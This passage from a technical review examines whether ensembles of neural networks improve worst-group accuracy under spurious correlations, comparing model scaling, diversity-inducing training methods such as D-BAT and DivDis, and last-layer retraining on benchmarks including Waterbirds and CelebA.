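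Shifts such as new photographs or added blur make classification harder, but they do not systematically reverse a spurious correlation. When the data contain a spurious correlation, accuracy on unshifted data can be a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) finds a moon-shaped rather than linear relation between accuracies on different subpopulations.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that, on coloured digits with many wrong training labels, networks that did better on ordinary data did worse when the colour correlation weakened. The relation was positive when few labels were wrong, and it reversed only when the networks fitted all of the noisy labels. Stopping training early prevented the reversal. On data with many wrong labels, an ensemble that followed the single-network trend would lose shifted accuracy as it gained ordinary accuracy.

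*ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that methods for estimating accuracy on shifted data without labels also fail on groups defined by a strong spurious correlation. On subpopulations without such a correlation, their estimates ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

One could instead plot worst-group accuracy against average accuracy for many single networks and check whether ensembles lie above the trend. On Waterbirds, this would require many networks, because worst-group accuracy varies much more from run to run than average accuracy does. With only a few runs, an ensemble could land one or two points above the trend by chance.

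The benefit of ensembling also depends on the kind of spurious feature. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) distinguishes features that point to one wrong class, such as a sea background that suggests a ship, from weaker ones associated with several classes. It finds that ensembling helps on images with the weaker kind. This fits Lin and colleagues' results, where ensembling worked best when misleading features spread the errors over many classes. Because the background in Waterbirds always points to one class, gains on ordinary shifted photographs may overstate how much ensembling helps on Waterbirds.

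### What a larger network does for the worst group

If a larger network also improves worst-group accuracy, an ensemble needs a larger gain to justify its extra computation. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* tests this with standard training, varying the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT. The tasks are Waterbirds, MultiNLI, blond hair in CelebA, and lipstick in CelebA with earrings as the spurious feature. All networks trained to convergence, and the settings were the same for every size within a series of networks.

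Larger pretrained networks did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-152 had about 18% less worst-group error than a ResNet-18. On the two CelebA tasks, the size of pretrained networks made little difference. Larger size neither helped nor hurt networks trained from random weights.

The study did not test ensembles, but its larger networks provide a baseline for them. A ResNet-152 has roughly five times as many weights as a ResNet-18, so it should be compared with an ensemble of five ResNet-18s. If the 18% reduction is in percentage points, voting could match it only if two ResNet-18s disagreed on at least 18% of the worst group, because the gain from voting cannot exceed the disagreement rate. On CelebA, where greater depth and width did not help, even a modest gain from ensembling would make the ensemble better than a single network of similar total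 size.

The benefit of size also depends on how training handles unequal classes. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pretrained networks with between 3.4 million and 101 million parameters. They balanced the classes, which requires no group labels, using methods such as discarding examples from the larger class. With a suitable balancing method, larger networks had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted every training example and up to 40 among those that did not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, larger networks did no better or did worse, and the harm was greatest on CivilComments.

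This partly conflicts with the earlier conclusion that larger networks do not hurt the worst group. When LaBonte and colleagues repeated the ResNet experiments with class balancing, the benefit of size grew much larger on Waterbirds. On CelebA, balancing raised accuracy at every size but did not change the trend. A comparison at equal compute should use the same balancing method for the ensemble and the larger network. Otherwise, a gain from balancing could be mistaken for a gain from ensembling, or the reverse.

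### Whether the 2022 finding has held

Abe and colleagues claimed that ensembles have no effective robustness and that a suitable larger network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble. Later work has treated these two claims differently.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of the second claim for random-feature models. Such a model computes a large number of fixed random functions of the input and learns only how to weight them. Let $h_{\mathcal W}$ be a model with random functions $\mathcal W$, more of them than training examples, and let $h_\infty$ be the corresponding model with infinitely many. If both fit the training data exactly with the smallest possible weights, then under mild conditions

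$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal W}\big[h_{\mathcal W}(x)\big]=h_\infty(x)$$

The left-hand side is the prediction of an infinitely large ensemble. With a finite budget, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of random functions make similar predictions with high probability.

The equality holds at every input $x$, so in this model an infinite ensemble and an infinitely wide network would do equally well on every group. However, the theorem is about regression, and random-feature models cannot learn new features, so it leaves out how networks come to rely on the background rather than the bird. If the theorem did carry over to CelebA, the flat results for larger networks would suggest that ensembles add little there either. Ko and colleagues did find a gain on blond men, but from a very low baseline.

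Language models provide evidence against the second claim. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trains models repeatedly on a fixed set of 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), with carefully tuned regularisation. As a single model grows, its estimated log-loss approaches 3.43. An ensemble of 300-million-parameter models approaches 3.34 as members are added, and three members are enough to bring the loss below 3.43. When data are scarce, then, a single model trained this way may never match the ensemble, however large it is.

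Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, find more mixed results in models trained in more usual ways. An ensemble beats a larger model if averaging reduces log-loss by more than the extra size would. Both benefits shrink as models grow, but the benefit of averaging shrinks more slowly, so ensembles become more competitive. Most of the ensembles tested on ordinary text still lost to a single model with the same budget. For one family of models, a pair is estimated to start winning somewhere between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member, if the trends continue.

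In one comparison, whether a pair of models beat a single model of "equal size" depended on how that term was defined. A pair of 371-million-parameter models had a log-loss of 0.5594 per byte of text, lower than the 0.5650 of a single 759-million-parameter model trained on the same amount of data. But a single 598-million-parameter model matched the pair's 0.5594 using nearly the same training compute and more data.

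On specialised material such as chess games, chemical notation and computer-checked proofs, many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. Some of this material differs from the training data, so this is the closest of these results to a test under shift. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues say that their findings go against those of Abe and colleagues. The findings weaken the claim that a larger model can replace an ensemble, at least for a fixed budget, but they do not contradict the finding about effective robustness. An ensemble can beat a single model with the same budget on both ordinary and shifted data while staying on the line that relates the two accuracies.

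None of these language-model comparisons includes accuracy by group, and log-loss can improve in a group while accuracy falls. Schweighofer and colleagues did measure results by group, but they compared ensembles with single networks of the same architecture, so a larger single network might produce equally uneven gains. Hidayat's experiment with digits on misleading backgrounds is closer to a direct test, and the result of its size-matched comparison depended on the architecture.

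## Changing the members to test the diagnosis

If seed ensembles fail on minority groups because their members rely on the same spurious feature, ensembles whose members rely on different features should do better on those groups, even where adding seeds does not help. Several methods train such members, and most of the papers that introduce them also report results for a plain ensemble. Comparing the two ensembles is a good test of the diagnosis only if they differ in little besides the features their members use.

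### Penalising members that use the same features

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, train a collection of classifiers together and penalise pairs that respond to the same changes in the input. A shared feature extractor turns training image $k$ into a vector $h_k$, and each classifier $g_i$ is a small network that takes this vector as input. The gradient $\nabla g_i(h)$ of the classifier's top class score shows which features that score depends on. Training minimises

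$$\sum_i R(g_i)+\lambda\sum_{i\ne j}\sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k)\cdot\nabla g_j(h_k)$$

where $R(g_i)$ is the ordinary training loss of classifier $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose $h$ has one coordinate for the background and one for the bird. Two classifiers that use only the background might both have the gradient $(1,0)$, which gives a penalty of 1. If one switches to the bird, its gradient becomes $(0,1)$ and the penalty falls to 0. When both features predict the training labels equally well, the switch doesn't increase the training loss.

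The main experiment extends Shah and colleagues' stacked images to collages of four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a photograph. All four blocks predict the label in training. Each of four tests randomises every block except one, so a network does well only if it uses that block. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each collection on each test.

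| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 networks, different seeds | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 networks with the penalty | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 networks with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 networks with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One network, only this block predictive | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

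All 32 seeds produced networks that used only the digit. With the same data and the same number of networks, the penalty produced networks that used each of the other blocks. Picking the best network by test accuracy inflates a collection's score, but the best of the networks trained without the penalty was picked the same way and still scored at chance.

The experiment doesn't show that a majority vote would succeed. Most of the penalised networks still used the simpler blocks, and a typical network did well on only one test, so the majority would probably be wrong whenever the photograph was the core feature.

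The effect was smaller on natural images. Biased Activity Recognition is a dataset of six activities whose test photographs show unfamiliar places, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. Combining classifiers trained from 64 seeds raised accuracy from an average of 62.0% to 63.1%, while an ensemble of 64 classifiers penalised for similarity to each other reached 66.1%. But an ensemble trained with a penalty on large class scores, which doesn't compare members, reached 65.2%, so about two thirds of the three-point advantage didn't require penalising similarity.

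Teney and colleagues also used PACS, where networks train on three visual styles, such as cartoons and sketches, and are tested on a fourth. Averaged over the four test styles, a single network and an ensemble of 64 seeds both scored 82.0%. With the diversity penalty, a typical member scored 82.9% and the best member 84.2%, but averaging all 64 members' predictions scored only 82.5%.

### Disagreement on unlabelled images

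The gradient penalty uses only the training images, where the core and spurious features nearly always agree. Unlabelled images where these features conflict offer a more direct way to separate the members.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT, which trains one network in the usual way and then a second that must fit the training labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images from another distribution. In a two-class task, the penalty on an unlabelled image is

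$$-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two networks' class probabilities. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would name different classes if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If both give "landbird" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20.

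Given an unlabelled photograph of a waterbird on land, a first network that relies on the background predicts "landbird", so the second has to predict "waterbird" to disagree. It can do this and still fit the training labels by using the bird instead of the background. Pagliardini and colleagues prove a simple version of this argument for two binary features that both match the label throughout training. If the first network uses one feature and the unlabelled data evenly cover the feature combinations missing from training, the second network's optimal solution uses only the other feature.

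On images that stack a digit on a photograph, standard training scored 50.0% when only the photograph predicted the label. The better of two D-BAT networks scored 73.3% with unlabelled images from the test distribution, but 58.0% when the unlabelled photographs showed other objects, such as frogs and cats. Pagliardini and colleagues didn't run plain ensembles on this data because they expected every member to fail. They did run plain ensembles of two networks on two natural datasets, and the next table shows the results. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue scans in which the test images come from a new hospital.

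| Test accuracy | Waterbirds | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, better network | 86.0% | 80.3% |
| Standard training, ensemble | 85.8% | 80.9% |
| D-BAT, better network | 88.7% | 93.1% |
| D-BAT, ensemble | 87.5% | 91.9% |

Adding a second network trained from a different seed barely improved accuracy on either dataset, whereas adding one trained with D-BAT to disagree with the first helped on both, especially on Camelyon17. These accuracies cover the whole test set, so the Waterbirds result doesn't show that worst-group accuracy improved. D-BAT also used unlabelled test images, which the plain ensemble didn't have. When the unlabelled scans came from a different hospital than the test scans, the D-BAT ensemble's accuracy on Camelyon17 was 85.9%, about halfway between the plain ensemble's accuracy and the first D-BAT result.

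The method can also fail if the unlabelled images look too different from the training images. The second network can then learn to tell the two sets apart and reverse its answer only on the unlabelled images, so that it disagrees as required without learning a new feature.

### Independent predictions and a few labels

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address a related problem with a method called DivDis. A second classifier that always reversed the first one's answer would disagree completely while using the same feature. DivDis therefore trains two classification heads on a shared network and makes their predictions on unlabelled images close to statistically independent. It minimises their mutual information,

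$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

which is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. If the unlabelled images show equal numbers of both kinds of bird, each half on land and half on water, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background produce all four pairs of answers equally often. Their mutual information is zero. Two heads that always give opposite answers have mutual information of $\ln 2=0.69$, the same as two heads that always agree. A further term stops a head from giving nearly every unlabelled image the same label.

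After training, someone labels the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, usually 16 of them, and keeps the head that is right more often. In a two-class task, exactly one head is right whenever they predict different classes, so each label on such an image is evidence for one head over the other.

The most informative experiment removes the 240 minority images from the Waterbirds training set, which makes the background a perfect predictor. Every method in the table uses two members.

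| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 34.8% |
| Plain ensemble, keeping the better member | 36.0% |
| Gradient penalty of Teney and colleagues | 33.4% |
| DivDis | 82.4% |

The second row is a control. Using the same labelling procedure to choose a member added only 1.2 points to the plain ensemble, because neither seed had produced a good classifier. More seeds would be unlikely to close the gap. If such networks averaged about 35% on the same worst group, a vote among any number of them could reach at most about 70%, twice their mean accuracy.

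The comparison does not control for access to unlabelled images. DivDis used unlabelled images from the validation set, which includes examples of the missing groups, such as waterbirds on land, and the plain ensemble did not. The disagreement term needs those images, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Results on Camelyon17 suggest that unlabelled images alone are not enough. DivDis reached 90.4% there, while five other methods that also used unlabelled images scored between 67.7% and 86.7%.

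The poor result for the gradient penalty is less conclusive because Lee and colleagues used their own implementation with two members, while Teney and colleagues trained between 8 and 96 and found that larger collections worked better.

Disagreement was much less useful on CelebA. With its original training data, DivDis reached 55.0% on the worst group, not far above the 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for standard training. Their own method, which retrains a network with extra weight on the examples it first got wrong, reached 81.1% when they tuned it for worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, DivDis reached 85.6% and Liu and colleagues' method reached 86.7%. DivDis's two heads could differ on portraits in many ways, such as by using age, lighting or background, so the second head may have learned something other than hair colour.

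But DivDis depended less on group labels for tuning. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy instead, DivDis still scored 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, while Liu and colleagues' method fell to 62.5% and 40.6%.

### Training the next network on unused features

Morwani and colleagues found that a small Waterbirds network used only a few directions in its pretrained input features. Building on this, their method, OrthoP, takes the main directions from a first network's first-layer weights, projects them out of every input and trains a second network on what is left. It needs no unlabelled images or extra labels to make the networks differ.

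They prove that, on the artificial data covered by their simplicity-bias theorem, the second network uses only the coordinates that the first ignores. On Waterbirds, OrthoP reduced the overlap between two networks' mistakes from 97.1% with independent training to 85.5%, and the correlation between their scores within each class from 99.66% to 93.81%.

Both pairs used the same pretrained features, so the comparison shows fairly clearly that removing the directions the first network used reduces the similarity of errors more than changing the seed does. But the overlap was still large, and Morwani and colleagues didn't report worst-group accuracy. They tested the combined networks by adding random noise to the pretrained features. The OrthoP pair withstood the noise much better than two independently trained networks, but noise doesn't make the background point to the wrong class.

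### Diversity does not identify the core feature

None of these methods can determine from the training data alone which member to trust. Suppose the bird and the background both match the label in every training image. The same images and labels would then suit a task where the background is the core feature and the bird is spurious. Any method that uses only those data must return the same classifiers for both tasks, so it can't select the right one for each. Teney and colleagues make this point about their activity dataset, which could equally be used to train a network to recognise places.

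A few labelled images on which the features conflict may provide enough extra information, as in DivDis. An expert could also inspect maps of the image regions that each member uses. On stacked images, Lee and colleagues found that one head focused on the digit and the other on the photograph, so someone who knew the task could choose between them without new labels.

Without such information, the averaged prediction depends on how many members favor each class and how confident they are, so the other members can still outweigh a network that uses the bird. This may explain why the better D-BAT network was 1.2 points more accurate than the D-BAT ensemble on both natural datasets.

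### Core features that the last layer underweights

A network may also have learned the core feature but give it too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this by placing the Waterbirds test birds on plain grey backgrounds. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 73.8% on the worst group with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. Even a network trained without any minority images improved from 38.4% to 94%. Both grey-background scores were close to the 95.5% of a network trained and tested on grey backgrounds.

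Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's class scores on Waterbirds are roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. This gives a simple account of what averaging can't fix. Let $u_m$ be the support that member $m$ gives the correct class because of the bird, and let $v_m$ be the weight it places on the background. On a waterbird on land, the background counts against the correct class, so the average score of $M$ members is

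$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(u_m-v_m)=\bar u-\bar v$$

If $\bar u=2$ and $\bar v=3$, the score for a waterbird on land is −1 and the prediction is wrong. Adding seeds would make the estimates of these two averages more precise. Halving the weight on the background would raise the score to 0.5 and correct the prediction. The score for a waterbird on water would fall from 5 to 3.5, and that prediction would stay correct.

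Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which Kirichenko and colleagues propose, makes this kind of change by keeping the trained feature extractor and replacing the last layer. It fits the new layer by logistic regression on held-out images, with equal numbers from each group. It repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
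|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose by 18 points while average accuracy fell by 3.9. The large groups dominate the average, so it falls when the network stops using a background that usually helps.

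Kirichenko and colleagues didn't compare DFR with a seed ensemble, but the vote-counting ceiling allows a rough comparison. If networks with standard training average 46.9% on blond men in CelebA, a majority vote of five can't exceed 78.2%, about ten points below the retrained network. DFR uses more information, though, because it needs group labels for the held-out examples to balance the data, while the plain network in the table used none.

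The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights, so many of their bird features may have come from pretraining. To test networks without pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a simple digit on top and a harder core feature below. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on that feature alone.

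When the correlation was perfect, the original networks scored 0% on the worst group. A new last layer still recovered the core feature well when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. So, except in the most difficult cases, Shah and colleagues' finding that networks ignore the harder feature describes the networks' predictions better than their internal features.

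In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues applied the same retraining to networks trained with group DRO, a method that minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 90.6% with group DRO and 68.8% with standard training. After both networks received a new last layer, it was 90.0% with group DRO and 91.1% with standard training. Group DRO's features were therefore no more useful than those from standard training, and its advantage came mainly from weighting features better.

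These results change the diagnosis slightly. Networks with different seeds may all contain good bird features and still make the same error because their last layers all give too much weight to background features. In that case, the networks don't need to learn new features, as long as balanced examples are available.

### Several diverse classifiers on one set of features

*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) combines retraining with an ensemble. The method freezes a trained feature extractor and replaces its last layer with 15 classifiers, each with one learned point, or prototype, per class. Each classifier assigns a class a higher probability the closer the image's features lie to that class's prototype, and the ensemble averages the 15 sets of probabilities.

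Training each classifier on a different random subset of held-out data makes the classifiers differ, as does a penalty that discourages prototypes of the same class from pointing in similar directions. Each subset contains equal numbers of examples from each class or, if group labels are available, from each group. The table shows worst-group accuracy for some of the nine datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Ensemble, class-balanced | Ensemble, group-balanced |
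|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 77.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| CelebA | 66.5% | 84.6% | 90.3% |
| MetaShift | 80.0% | 83.6% | 91.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.5% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.4% | 68.9% | 70.8% |

On MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs in different settings, ensembling raised worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 83.6% and average accuracy from 93.2% to 93.8%. Networks trained with less augmentation and for less time had a higher baseline and a smaller gain in worst-group accuracy, from 82.1% to 84.1%. Retraining a single last layer with extra weight on rarer classes scored 85.1%, better than either class-balanced ensemble. Group-balanced subsets raised the ensemble's accuracy by a further 8.1 points, more than twice the initial 3.6-point gain.

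To and colleagues say the class-balanced results need no group annotations, but they also say they chose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which would require group labels.

The headline results come from changing the last layer, its training data, the balance of those data and the number of classifiers at once. An ablation separates some of these factors. When every classifier trained on the same subset without the similarity penalty, a setup close to a seed ensemble of last layers, adding classifiers helped at first but the gains soon stopped. With the number of classifiers fixed, training on random subsets improved accuracy and adding the penalty improved it further, so diversity helped.

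A second ablation varies the number of classifiers. Averaged over four datasets, with and without group labels, worst-group accuracy was 2.4% higher in relative terms with 5 diverse classifiers than with one. The gain was 3.7% with 15 classifiers and no higher with 25 or 40. On the same datasets and settings, the full method improved on standard training by about 16% on average. By this rough comparison, only about a quarter of the improvement came from using more than one classifier, and most of the rest came from retraining on balanced data.

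The type of classifier also mattered. Ensembles of linear last layers trained on random group-balanced subsets did about as well as DFR, while prototype ensembles of the same size did better. This is evidence in favor of prototypes, but it is little evidence about whether a shared spurious feature limited the linear ensembles.

### A minimum recall for every member

OxEnsemble, a method from Rystrøm and colleagues, requires each member to reach a minimum recall in every demographic category before it joins the vote, but doesn't require members to differ. As described earlier, a vote preserves that minimum if the ensemble is competent in each group.

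The ensemble has 21 members on a shared, frozen image network. Each member trains on a different part of the data and has separate heads to predict the diagnosis and the patient's group. The researchers then combine each member's heads into one classifier, using that member's held-out data to choose weights that maximise accuracy while meeting the recall requirement. Training and setting the weights require group labels, but classifying new patients does not.

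This approach suits medical datasets with few cases in some categories, because each member can hold out different examples while the ensemble as a whole still learns from all the data outside the test set. With the shared image network, the ensemble processes an image about as fast as a single classifier.

Rystrøm and colleagues use a measure called FairAUC because recall alone would reward a classifier that diagnosed everyone as sick. For each minimum recall between 50% and 100%, they find the highest accuracy a method achieves while its worst category meets that minimum, and they average these accuracies. The table shows results for two sets of skin images, with categories based on skin type in Fitzpatrick17k and age in HAM10000.

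| Method | Fitzpatrick17k | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, standard training | 51.3% | 65.7% |
| Baseline ensembles | 57.0% and 58.9% | 69.2% and 69.8% |
| OxEnsemble | 67.7% | 71.1% |

The higher Fitzpatrick17k baseline adjusts the ensemble's decision thresholds for each category after training, while the lower one uses OxEnsemble's members without the recall requirement. The 10.7-point difference between the lower baseline and OxEnsemble is good evidence that constraining the members matters. It doesn't show that the unconstrained members shared a spurious feature, because unequal recall can also result from few examples of a category or a poorly placed threshold.

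On HAM10000, the constraint made less difference, and ensembles without it achieved most of the benefit. OxEnsemble gained 5.4 points over standard training, the unconstrained ensembles gained 3.5 to 4.1, and a single network with a similar constraint gained 2.2, reaching 67.9%.

FairAUC showed no consistent trend as the number of members grew from 3 to 21 on either dataset, although the confidence intervals were wide. This fits the idea that members' quality matters more than their number. In a further check, ensembles whose members had to reach a recall above 70% were competent in every group, while ensembles below that level gave mixed results.

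### Information required and factors changed

The methods differ greatly in what they need beyond ordinary training labels, and the comparisons differ in how many other things change.

| Method | Extra information | Differences from the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty (Teney and colleagues) | Something to identify the right member | The penalty |
| D-BAT (Pagliardini and colleagues) | Unlabelled images, and validation labels to choose a member | Disagreement and unlabelled images |
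| DivDis (Lee and colleagues) | Unlabelled images and usually 16 labels | Disagreement and unlabelled images |
| OrthoP (Morwani and colleagues) | None | The input features left for the second network |
| DFR (Kirichenko and colleagues) | Held-out images with group labels | The last layer, its data and their balance |
| Diverse prototypes (To and colleagues) | Held-out class labels, with group labels optional for balancing | The last layer, its data, their balance, diversity and size |
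| OxEnsemble (Rystrøm and colleagues) | Group labels for training and validation | The recall requirement and how the heads are combined |

The collage experiment isolates the cause best, because the penalty is the only difference between 32 networks that all use the digit and 32 that together use all four blocks. However, it measures the best member, on artificial images. Neither of the two comparisons that change only what members can use or share (the gradient penalty and OrthoP) reports a gain in worst-group accuracy from averaging. DivDis provides the strongest evidence on worst-group accuracy, since its control rules out member selection as the main cause, but its training set had no minority images and it chooses between two heads instead of combining their votes.

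When group labels are available, making the members differ helps much less. With group-balanced data, the diverse prototypes scored 94.1% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 92.9% and 88.3% for DFR, which retrains the last layer of a single network. The advantage was 0.6 points on MultiNLI and 0.7 on CivilComments. Some of these gains may come from differences in feature extractor or classifier type, so diversity may contribute even less.
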